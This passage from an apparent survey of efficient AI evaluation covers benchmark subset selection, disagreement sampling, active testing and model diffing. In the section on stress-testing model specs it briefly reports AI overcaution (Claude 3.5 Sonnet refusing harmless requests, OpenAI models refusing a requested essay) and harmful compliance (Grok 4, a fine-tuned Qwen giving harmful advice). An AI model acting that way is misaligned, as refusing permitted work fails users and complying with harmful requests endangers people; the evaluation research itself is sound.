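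*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the approach to safety instead of correctness. One of its methods ranks items by Fisher information, which for a single ability is α²p(1 − p), where α is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing it. Fisher information is highest for discriminating items that a model is as likely to pass as to fail. The method sums each item's information over the source models and keeps the items with the highest totals.

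Before that step, the procedure discards items on which the source models hardly differ. This makes sense for measuring differences among known models, but it could remove an item that every past model handled safely and a new model would not.

### Choosing items without past results

A new benchmark or set of conversation logs has no past results to cluster. Running many source models on it first would cancel much of the saving from using a subset, so some methods rely on the items themselves or on a single model.

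*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) selects questions using the activity inside one model, called the indicator. For each question, it records which of the model's neurons (its small computing units) contribute strongly to the answer. It then builds the subset one question at a time, always adding the question that brings in the most neurons not yet covered. In the paper's illustration, three questions about network security activate overlapping neurons and a fourth, about law, activates different ones, so the best pair is the law question and one of the other three.

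Collections shrink by very different amounts under this rule. With Qwen2.5-7B as the indicator, 125 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, covered 80% of the neurons that the whole test activates. Those questions are 1.2% of the test. MMLU, with Llama 3.1 8B as the indicator, needed 2,082 questions, or 14.8%. Those 2,082 included all 57 subjects, whereas the 100 questions from tinyBenchmarks included only 46. Most of that difference probably comes from size, since 100 questions average fewer than two per subject.

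The rule gives no weights, so a hundred near-identical questions may count for no more than one unusual question. This is fine for covering the range of questions but can distort an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. On the MMLU subset chosen with Llama, models' scores differed from their full scores by 0.9 points on average. With Qwen2.5-7B as the indicator, a subset of the same size differed by 10.9 points and also ranked the models less accurately. Wang and colleagues argue that the ranking matters more than the score. Without some form of weighting, their method is unsuitable for estimating prevalence.

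Facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, works from a measure of similarity between items. If wᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j, the method looks for the subset A that maximises

f(A) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈A wᵢⱼ

so every item in the collection counts through its closest match in the subset. Anchor Points has the same objective with correlation as the similarity, because minimising a sum of (1 − correlation) is the same as maximising the sum of the correlations. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses facility location to choose whole benchmarks, again with similarities taken from past scores.

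*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the text instead. It joins each prompt to its reference answer and converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Starting from an empty subset, it repeatedly adds the prompt that raises f the most. This procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible f, although a high f does not guarantee accurate scores.

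Almost any two prompts are slightly similar, so the first few choices capture nearly all of f and the later ones hardly matter. To correct this, the researchers keep only the cn/k largest similarities for each prompt, where n is the number of prompts, k is the size of the subset and c is a constant. With 61,498 prompts, a subset of 100 and c = 1, they keep 615 similarities per prompt. They set c using past results from some of their models, so the method still relies on some scores.

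On 35 benchmarks and 18 recent models, choosing the subset by the text of the questions predicted scores better than methods based on past results. Yao and colleagues found that 18 models were too few for a stable fit of item response theory. Vivek and colleagues, by contrast, had found that similar wording was a poor guide to similar performance. Of the six subjects they examined, high-school and college physics shared the most vocabulary, yet models' results on the two were often uncorrelated. The findings may differ because text separates mathematics from coding well enough to spread a subset over 35 benchmarks, but is little help in telling which of two physics questions is harder.

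The subsets contained only 70 to 200 prompts, so the smallest averaged two prompts per benchmark. An overall score can still be accurate because errors in different areas can cancel. If a subset overstates coding by 5 points and understates mathematics by 5, the average of the two is still correct. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the error within each of five areas of ability, which is worth doing whenever a mixed collection is condensed.

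### Run records from agents

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectories, the step-by-step records of what a coding agent did and what it saw in response, to select tasks. Two failed tasks look the same in a table of outcomes, but their trajectories may show that the agent failed one because it repeated the same command and the other because it never ran the tests.

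They first group tasks by how often the agent solved them in earlier full runs. Three earlier runs give four groups, from never solved to always solved, and each group gets a share of the subset proportional to its size. Within each group, they choose tasks using embeddings of the trajectories instead of at random. Before computing the embeddings, they delete phrases such as "tests passed" and the names of software projects, because these would partly sort the runs by outcome or project instead of by the agent's behaviour.

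Each trajectory becomes one long list of numbers containing the average of its steps, their variation, and the first, middle and last steps. Choosing the tasks closest to the average of each group worked best overall among several methods compared on these lists, including medoids and facility location.

The method was tested on past runs of coding agents, with tasks always chosen using earlier runs and estimates checked on later ones. The tests used 1,000 overlapping collections of 250 tasks, so a 10% subset had 25 tasks. The typical error in the share of tasks solved was 4.3 percentage points when the model changed and 4.0 when the whole agent framework changed. The largest error for a collection was usually about 9 points. For six full runs on 500 tasks, a 10% subset would have cut token use from 3.44 billion to about 345 million (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for).

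This is a reasonable way to catch a large drop in performance during development, but a drop of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Choosing the most typical tasks also leaves out unusual ones. Ayyad and colleagues tried reserving a tenth of each group's places for outliers, and this version did better when most tasks in a collection were failures. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) also measures the agent's process as well as its final result.

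### Matching several properties at once

Instead of clustering, an evaluator can state what the subset should preserve and search for items that preserve it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChartAct*, did this for 1,440 questions about interactive charts, where a model has to hover over or click on parts of a chart to find the answer. They ran eight cheaper models on everything and chose 300 questions for testing more expensive ones. Their search minimises

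L = 5Δ(accuracy) + 2Δ(gaps) + 2Δ(difficulty) + 1.2Δ(type)

where each Δ measures how far the subset differs from the full set in one respect.

| Term | What the subset should preserve |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The score of each of the eight source models |
| Gaps | The difference in score between each pair of source models |
| Difficulty | The share of questions that none, one, two, and so on up to all eight models solved |
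| Type | The share of line charts, bar charts, pie charts and other kinds |

The search adds one question at a time, drawing at random from the eight best candidates but favouring the better ones. It then tries up to 25,000 swaps between chosen and unchosen questions and accepts only those that lower L. The source models' scores on the finished subset differed from their full scores by about 0.1 points on average, and their ranking was unchanged.

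Huang and colleagues checked this on the same eight models they had used to choose the questions, so the result shows that the search worked, as the perfect fit did for models A to D, but it is weak evidence about other models. They then used the subset to test Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 84.5%, compared with 66.0% for the best of the eight source models. The search could distinguish between questions that all eight had failed only by chart type, and a much stronger model will solve some of those questions and not others. If the 300 questions were no better than a random draw for such a model, the standard error on each score would be about 2 points. Even then, Claude's 26-point lead over GPT-5.5 would be too large to attribute to sampling error, but a 1-point difference would not be.

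The test had two versions, one with the chart alone and one with the chart inside a busy web page, and the researchers chose a separate 300 questions for each. A model's results on the two versions therefore can't be paired question by question, which makes the comparison less precise than if both versions had used the same questions.

A better check is to choose the subset using all the models but one, test it on the model left out, and repeat this for each model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. It looks for the smallest subset that preserves the agents' rankings, and the size of that subset depends heavily on the collection. For OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, while OSWorld2 required 52 of 63.

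Even a perfect subset only reproduces the results of the full collection, which may not be the results the evaluator needs. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) learns each item's weight from which of two models a user would prefer, rather than using the item's share of the collection. Automated ratings of helpfulness and honesty stand in for real users. Weights learned from the results of thousands of smaller models put 62% to 78% of pairs of very large models in the preferred order, depending on the rating, compared with 48% to 57% for the unweighted benchmarks. About 1,500 of the 21,000 questions were enough to keep most of that accuracy.

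## Picking the inputs on which models disagree

A condensed subset has to reproduce the result of the whole collection, which includes many items that all the models handle equally well. Other researchers consider testing on those items wasted effort because it doesn't reveal differences between the models, so they concentrate on items where the models' answers differ.

Such items are common even when models have similar scores. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, report that classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% still disagreed on 11% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models on the reasoning benchmark BBH and found that models with similar accuracy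 can succeed on different items. Some of the differences probably had little to do with reasoning, because items that separated the models in similar ways often shared a correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". A model that tends to answer "Yes" will disagree with others on many items for that reason alone.

### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, applied the argument to image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Running a classifier on one more image takes very little computation, but paying people to label the image is expensive. Their maximum discrepancy competition therefore runs all the classifiers on a very large set of unlabelled images, and people label only the few on which two classifiers differ most.

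The size of a disagreement depends on how far apart the two answers are in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. If one classifier labels an image "chihuahua", the distance is small if the other labels it as a different breed of dog and large if the other labels it "watermelon". For each pair of classifiers, the researchers keep the k images with the largest distances and ask people whether each image contains what each classifier named. With m classifiers, people need to check at most m(m − 1)k/2 images, however large the collection is.

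One study compared 11 classifiers on 168,000 images from the photo site Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, it selected 30 images on which the two disagreed and both were at least 80% confident, giving 1,650 images to label. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of these. Both were right on 32.9%, which can happen when a picture contains two objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%.

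The competition separated models that ImageNet, the standard test for such classifiers, could not. VGG16BN scored 73.36% on ImageNet and ResNet34 scored 73.31%, but the competition ranked VGG16BN above ResNet34. It also ranked VGG16BN above ResNet101, which had scored 4 points higher on ImageNet. Overall, the two rankings had a correlation of just under 0.9. The chosen images also revealed tendencies that nobody had listed in advance, such as confidently labelling an image as a toaster because it contained toasted bread.

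Wang and colleagues say their method measures performance only relative to other models, so it should complement ordinary accuracy tests. Like any comparison of two models, it misses the errors they share, which can be frequent. On a separate set of 7,500 difficult images, VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer 3,149 times.

### DISCO

The competition needs a new set of images for every pair of models. In *DISCO* (October 2025), Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues proposed choosing one set of items on which hundreds of source models disagree, and using it to predict a new model's score on the full benchmark. Their method works on multiple-choice questions, where each model assigns a probability to every option.

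They consider two measures of disagreement. The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. If pₘ is model m's list of probabilities, p̄ is the average list over M models and H is entropy, then

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

This is the uncertainty of the pooled answer minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. The predictive diversity score takes, for each option c, the highest probability that any model gives it, and adds these up:

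PDS = Σ꜀ maxₘ pₘ(c)

With 100 source models, the two measures behave as follows.

| Answers to one question | JSD | PDS |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 models are certain of A | 0 | 1 |
| All 100 are evenly torn between A and B | 0 | 1 |
| 50 are certain of A and 50 are certain of B | 1 bit | 2 |
| 99 are certain of A and one is certain of B | 0.08 bits | 2 |

A question on which every model is uncertain in the same way scores no higher than an easy one. The measures differ in the last row, where a single model that disagrees with the rest raises PDS as much as an even split does but hardly affects JSD. PDS therefore seems better for finding abnormal behaviour, provided that the abnormal model is among those already run.

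Rubinstein and colleagues also prove that JSD measures how much a single answer reveals about a model's score. Suppose someone picks a source model uniformly at random and shows you its answer to one question. By definition, the JSD is the amount of information this answer gives about which model was picked. The proof assumes that no two models have the same overall score, so knowing the score is equivalent to knowing the model, and the answer gives the same amount of information about both.

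The result is correct but limited in two ways. An answer counts as informative if it helps identify the model, even if the models that give it have nothing else in common. The result also applies to one question at a time, and the best individual questions do not necessarily make the best set. In the earlier example of six items and four models, items 1 to 5 each split the models two against two, so all five tie for first place. Items 1 and 2 split them the same way, so an evaluator who kept only those two could not tell model A from model B. Items 1 and 4 together would distinguish all four models.

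Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) account for this in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They add questions one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest ratio of relevance (how much it reveals about the overall score) to redundancy (how much it overlaps with the questions already chosen). In the example, this rule would select item 4 or 5 after item 1. However, results from Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that variety among the questions matters little in practice. When they required their selection to cover all 57 MMLU subjects equally, the ranking of models became slightly less accurate.

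DISCO predicts the target model's full score from the probabilities it gives to every option on every chosen question, not from the number of questions it gets right. DISCO joins these probabilities into one long list, called the model's signature, and shortens the list with a standard statistical method. It then gives the shortened list to a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, which was trained on the source models' signatures and full scores.

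They chose 100 MMLU questions using models published before 13 January 2024, then predicted the scores of about 40 newer ones.

| Choice of 100 questions | Basis of the estimate | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Share answered correctly | 3.45 points | 0.916 |
| Random | Signature | 1.81 points | 0.933 |
| Highest PDS | Signature | 1.07 points | 0.987 |

About two-thirds of the reduction in error came from the better predictor, which also works with random questions. Choosing questions by disagreement mattered more for the ranking, as expected from the argument for it.

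The 100 questions cut the time needed to test a model by 99.3%, from about 8.5 hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip) to under four minutes. This excludes the roughly 3,284 hours needed to run 385 source models on the full benchmark, which the savings would offset only after 389 new models. A developer testing hundreds of versions during training could reach that number, and one who can download past results avoids most of those hours. Someone comparing two models on newly collected prompts would do better to run both on everything. The method is also much weaker when there are few source models. The rank correlation was 0.844 with 30 of them and 0.652 with three.

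### Disagreement in free text

DISCO cannot handle translations, summaries or ordinary chat, because these have no fixed list of options. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, instead measure how similar the models' replies are. Their aim is to find the best of several models while paying for as few reference answers as possible. At each step they choose the prompt q with the lowest value of

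Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, and s is the similarity between the replies of models j and k. Someone then supplies a reference answer to that prompt, and the probabilities shift towards the models whose replies resemble it. As a model falls behind, its disagreements with the others count for less.

On 23 datasets, this rule needed between 15% and 82% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative to identify the best model reliably. But stopping early could be risky. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, when the rule was finding the best model in 70% of trials, the model it chose in the worst 5% of trials scored at least 14.4% below the best one, compared with 2.4% for random prompts. This disadvantage had gone by the time the rule succeeded in 80% of trials. The rule reduces annotation but not computing, since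 every model has to answer every prompt before the rule can choose the first one to annotate.

### What failure rates on the chosen items mean

Choosing items by disagreement exaggerates the differences between models. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 100,000 items and disagree on 1,000. The evaluator grades 500 random items from those 1,000 and another 500 from the rest. The new model fails on 100 of the items where the models disagree and 5 of the items where they agree, so its failure rate across all 1,000 graded items is 10.5%. But the models disagree on half of the graded items and only 1% of the full collection, so this figure doesn't measure how often the new model fails in use.

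Weighting corrects this, as it did for the dataset split evenly between English and other languages. Each graded item's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, which is the chance it had of entering the test dataset. The weight is the number of items in the collection that the graded item represents.

| | Answers differ | Answers match |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the collection | 1,000 | 99,000 |
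| Items graded | 500 | 500 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/2 | 1/198 |
| Weight of each item | 2 | 198 |
| Failures found | 100 | 5 |
| Estimated failures in the collection | 200 | 990 |

The estimated failure rate is (200 + 990)/100,000, or 1.19%. Most of the estimated failures are on items where the two models agree, and a search for disagreement would have skipped those items.

The weighted rate is unbiased but not very precise, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, compared with about 0.34 for a simple random sample of 1,000 items. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five failures with a weight of 198. If there had been three of these instead of five, the estimate would have been 0.79%. If the evaluator had known the failure rates in advance and wanted only the overall rate, the best division would have been about 39 items from the first group and 961 from the second.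 Sampling more items from a suspicious group can still be worthwhile for catching rare failures.

Sampling the disagreements works very well, however, for estimating the difference between the two models. Suppose the old model failed on 25 of the 500 items where the answers differ. On the matching items it gave the same answers as the new model and so failed on the same five. Its weighted rate is (50 + 990)/100,000, or 1.04%, and the new model's is 0.15 points higher. The uncertain 990 appears in both rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference is only about 0.02 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about ten items on which the models differ. Without the weights, the rates in the original sample would have been 10.5% for the new model and 3% for the old, a gap of 7.5 points, which is fifty times too large. The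 cancellation is exact only if matching answers always receive the same mark, as they do in multiple choice. Free-text replies are seldom identical, so two replies counted as matching may still differ slightly in wording, and that difference may make one of them a failure.

None of this is possible if the evaluator takes only the items with the most disagreement. Suppose the evaluator grades all 1,000 items on which the models differ and finds that the new model fails on 200. The other 99,000 items had no chance of selection, so no weighting of the graded items can account for them. The new model's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if it never fails on the ungraded items, to 99.2%, if it always does. *UPAL* (2011), a paper on choosing training data, proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as every item has a nonzero chance of selection in every round.

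DISCO takes the top-ranked items and uses a random forest to predict the overall score from a model's answers to them. Like other estimates based on source models, this prediction may fail for an unusual new model. If the items are instead sampled with known inclusion probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the overall score without assuming anything about how the new model behaves.

### Active testing

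Active testing chooses items by uncertainty, but draws them at random with known probabilities so that the evaluator can correct the result. Labelling only the items a model is least certain about would make the model look worse than it is, because those items tend to be harder than average. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues designed the method in *Active Testing* (2021) for cases where inputs are plentiful and correct answers are expensive to obtain.

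The procedure uses a surrogate, a second model that estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct. The evaluator uses these estimates to calculate the target model's expected loss on every item. The loss measures how wrong an answer is, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The evaluator then draws one item at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss, obtains the correct answer and records the actual loss. The evaluator can update the surrogate with each new answer before the next draw.

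The final estimate is a weighted average of the recorded losses. If the collection has N items, the evaluator will label M of them, and the item drawn at step m had a chance q of selection at that step, its weight is

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

At step m there are N − m + 1 items left, so a uniform draw gives q = 1/(N − m + 1) and v = 1. An item with twice that chance of being drawn has a weight of about a half, provided M is much smaller than N. The formula comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), which used it for choosing training data. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that correcting the bias sometimes brings no benefit in training, because a preference for difficult items can offset a model's tendency to fit its training data too closely; this offset does not occur in testing.

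If each item's chance of being picked were exactly proportional to its true loss, the loss times the weight would be the same for every item, and one label would be enough to calculate the average loss exactly. Real surrogates are imperfect, but a poor one only makes the estimate less precise and does not bias it. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the target model as its own surrogate, because it cannot disagree with itself and would therefore miss its own confident errors.

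Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for large models. Their surrogate's prompt contains a few labelled examples, and the surrogate never has to be retrained. With the loss they use, an item is more likely to be selected when the surrogate and target disagree more, and when the surrogate is more uncertain. They tested versions of Llama 2, a family of open models, on four text-classification tasks. Active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%, and a surrogate a tenth of the target's size was good enough. To match the median result, random sampling would have needed about 50% more labels.

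Active testing did badly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset. An item on which two models confidently agree is unlikely to be selected, so it has a large weight. If its label is wrong, the target appears to have made a serious error, and the weight multiplies that error. A real failure that the surrogate did not predict would have the same effect on the estimate, as with the five failures with a weight of 198. This matters for abnormal behaviour, which is inherently hard for a surrogate to predict.

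One safeguard is to make a small share of the draws uniform, as Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, no item's chance falls below a tenth of what it would be in simple random sampling, so no weight can be much above 10. They also make use of cheap labels for the whole collection, which for chatbots could come from an automated grader. For each item they draw, they replace the true loss ℓ with

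ℓ − λ(ℓ′ − R′)

where ℓ′ is the loss according to the cheap label, R′ is the average of ℓ′ over the whole collection, and λ controls the size of the adjustment. The adjustments average zero over the collection, so with λ fixed in advance even a biased grader leaves the estimate unbiased. If the grader is usually right, they also remove much of the variation between items. The method needed fewer labels than earlier forms of active testing in trials on images and numerical data, but those trials did not include language models.

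## Generating new inputs, in bulk or by an agent that searches

Every method so far starts from inputs somebody has already collected, and no collection has everything an evaluator might need. A product that has not launched has no logs, and a model with a new tool has no past conversations that use it. Other situations occur in real use, but so rarely that a sample contains hardly any of them.

For example, the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman did so on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But Kempf and colleagues found only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to bring out the assumption, and on those the model assumed a woman no more often than the original Gemma did.

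An evaluator can write such questions instead of waiting for users to send them, and language models now do most of the writing. A language model can write a large set at once for every model being compared to answer, or an agent can write a few prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next.

### Writing questions in bulk

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions to find weaknesses in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. For example, a specification may include instructions to assume good intentions and to avoid harm, but no rule for what to do when the two conflict.

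They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier research at Anthropic had identified in real conversations with its Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values, out of about 5.5 million possible pairs, and had a language model write a user's question for each pair that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one question, an internet company serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for equal access, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

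Many of the first drafts were too neutral to put a model under pressure. The researchers therefore had each question rewritten twice, once for a user who strongly favours one value and once for a user who favours the other. This tripled the number of questions, and just over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts. They split the generation about equally among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, because the models differed in style and tended to produce different topics.

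Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first described seven ways of responding to each question, from extreme opposition to a value (0) to extreme support for it (6), and a model then matched each answer to the closest description. If rᵢᵛ is model i's score on value v, the disagreement on a question is

D = maxᵥ SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ)

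where SD is the standard deviation and v is either of the question's two values. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must then be 3 or more points apart.

For a given gap between scores, D is largest when the models split evenly. If six models score 1 and six score 4, D is 1.5, but if eleven models score 6 and one scores 2, D is only 1.1. When eleven models give the same score, the twelfth can push D past the threshold only if its score is at the opposite end of the scale. The researchers therefore searched separately for outliers, which they defined as answers at least 4 points away from those of at least nine other models. The outlier count is more useful than D to an evaluator who suspects that one new model is abnormal.

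At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the questions, and much more widely on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Grok 4 produced the most outliers because it complied with requests that most models treated as harmful, such as a comedy routine about suicide with no warnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the second most because it refused some harmless requests, such as a letter to a grieving user in the voice of their late father.

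Disagreement also helped to locate faults in a specification. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules. The judges found all five in violation on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions and on 5.1% of questions where OpenAI's models had disagreed. These rates are rough because the judges agreed with one another only moderately. Selecting questions by disagreement also misses rules that every model breaks in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because the specification tells models to present any point of view on request.

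Zhang and colleagues designed every question to divide the models, so the figure of 220,000 does not mean that models differ on most of what users ask. They also warn that the values they used came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the judging, either of which could bias the results. Coverage of biological and chemical dangers also has a gap, because the generating models often refused to write questions about them. An evaluator who wants to test the most dangerous requests may need human writers or a generator without those safeguards.

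### Checking what the generator wrote

A generator can write thousands of questions that only reword the same few. To remove near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues used k-center selection. They converted each question into an embedding, started from one chosen at random, and repeatedly added the question farthest from those already chosen. They stopped when every remaining question was within a distance of 0.4 of a chosen one. This left about 300,000 questions. Unlike facility location, k-center selection favours unusual items at the edges of the collection.

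The number of questions that count as different depends heavily on the distance threshold. For example, two questions at a distance of 0.4 both come from parents of two who are considering working 70 to 80 hours a week at a start-up, one in a new job and the other as a co-founder. The researchers kept such pairs because models might still answer them differently. By their stricter count, at least 150,000 questions differed in topic or in the opinion the user expressed. The same pair of questions about crime statistics illustrates both 0.5 and 0.3, so their examples are an imperfect guide to the scale.

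Another common check is the average distance between all pairs of items. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used it to compare real conversations, rewritten versions of them, and conversations that a model had invented from scratch. The invented ones formed several dense clusters, while the rewritten ones were slightly more varied than the originals. This is a good reason to generate from real messages where any exist. However, in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a uniform sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, although a subset chosen for diversity was.

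Average pairwise distance can also hide duplicates. If a set contains 1,000 near-copies of one question and 1,000 near-copies of an unrelated one, about half of all pairs are far apart, so the average is fairly high even though the set contains only two distinct questions. The distance from each item to its nearest neighbour would reveal the duplicates.

Realism is harder to check. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstruction of each one. A judge model scored the messages for likeness to a human user, giving the real ones an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. It scored the real message higher in 63.2% of pairs and the reconstruction higher in 11.8%, with ties in the rest.

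*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging items one at a time can miss a fault in the set as a whole. A polite 16-word question is believable on its own, but not when nearly every question in the set is like it. The paper's framework therefore compares real and simulated users on eight features, including message length, emotion and errors.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' own for a university chatbot that looks up answers on faculty web pages. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the pages, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered. A typical generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?".

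| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share for the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page holds the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row covers three versions of the search system. On the generated questions, adding keyword matching raised the score from 84.9% to 89.6%. On the students' questions, the version with keyword matching scored 52.7%, against 54.5% without it. That gap is three of the 165 usable student questions, so it is safer to conclude that the advantage disappeared than to call the result a reversal of the ranking, as Kucia and Gawlik do. Each search with keyword matching still took 1.7 times as long. A system that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would also have scored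 54.5%.

Generating more questions would not have brought the generated set closer to the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how the questions were spread over topics. Random subsets of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by an average of 0.016 bits, while the full set differed from the students' questions by 0.203 bits. The students may have been terser than real users because they were answering a survey, and the researchers used the generator's default settings. Still, they suggest collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which takes little effort and would be enough to show the differences in length and topic.

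### Looking for unlisted differences with a fixed set

Zhang and colleagues set out to measure values. Model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models, does not require deciding in advance what to measure. Anthropic compares it to a programmer reviewing an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole program.

Kempf and colleagues did this with their 1,000 WildChat prompts. Before grouping the differences that Gemini 2.5 Flash had listed, they replaced the models' names with a placeholder, so that remarks about the same trait would be grouped together whichever model they described. Each group became one claim, such as "the preview uses more tables", if at least 65% of its remarks described the same model as having the trait.

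They tested the claims on 500 other prompts. A judge saw both models' replies to each prompt in random order and picked the one that showed the behaviour more strongly, or picked neither. The frequency of a claim is the share of prompts on which the judge picked a reply. Its accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the model named in the claim.

| Claim | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
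| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen trained on risky financial advice gives shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| The same Qwen model gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |

Earlier work combined the two measures into one score, equal to the frequency times (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. An evaluator looking for abnormal behaviour would care much more about the first. The harmful advice in the last row is an example of the first kind, but the evidence comes from only 17 prompts, and getting all 17 right is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

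Some false claims in a long list will still pass a test on held-out prompts. If 100 claims are all false and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, was between 0.4 and 0.95. They argue that such methods tend to generalise from a few striking examples.

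Their remedy is to spend half the queries on finding claims and the other half on testing them with new prompts. Each test produces an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the claimed pattern does not exist. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α when there are K claims, the evaluator accepts the k strongest, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least

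K/(αk)

With 20 claims and α = 0.1, a claim needs an e-value of 200 to pass alone, but only 40 if five pass together. The guarantee holds even when the claims overlap, as "shorter replies" and "fewer examples" would. In the experiments, the false discovery rate fell to about the target of 0.1, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with a further method, DISCO, which does not fix the number of claims in advance. It is unrelated to the DISCO method for multiple-choice questions.

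Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, applied a similar correction to pairs of models. They divided a fixed bank of prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of replies and proposed one difference. Another model then scored held-out replies for how well they fitted that description, without knowing which of the two compared models had written each one.

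To test the procedure, the researchers gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tried 36 personas four times each, using 35 groups of prompts about other personas. In all 144 runs, at least one validated claim described the hidden persona. This test was easy to pass, because a run needed only one match among up to 35 claims and the researchers had selected personas that show clearly in ordinary text. The more informative result is that, on average, 65% of the groups revealed the persona.

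### An agent that writes its own prompts

An evaluator who uses a fixed set of prompts cannot add new ones to investigate an unexpected response. If one model answers a single prompt in French, for example, the evaluator needs more prompts to learn whether the topic, the length or the wording caused it. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a diffing agent that writes these follow-up prompts itself.

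Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 short seed prompts to cover the usual range of requests, such as asking for the capital of Australia, and each run begins with one of them. The agent has up to 10 turns, and in each turn it can send new prompts to both models and ask for up to five replies per prompt from each. It never sees the models' reasoning. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its own hypothesis, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak.

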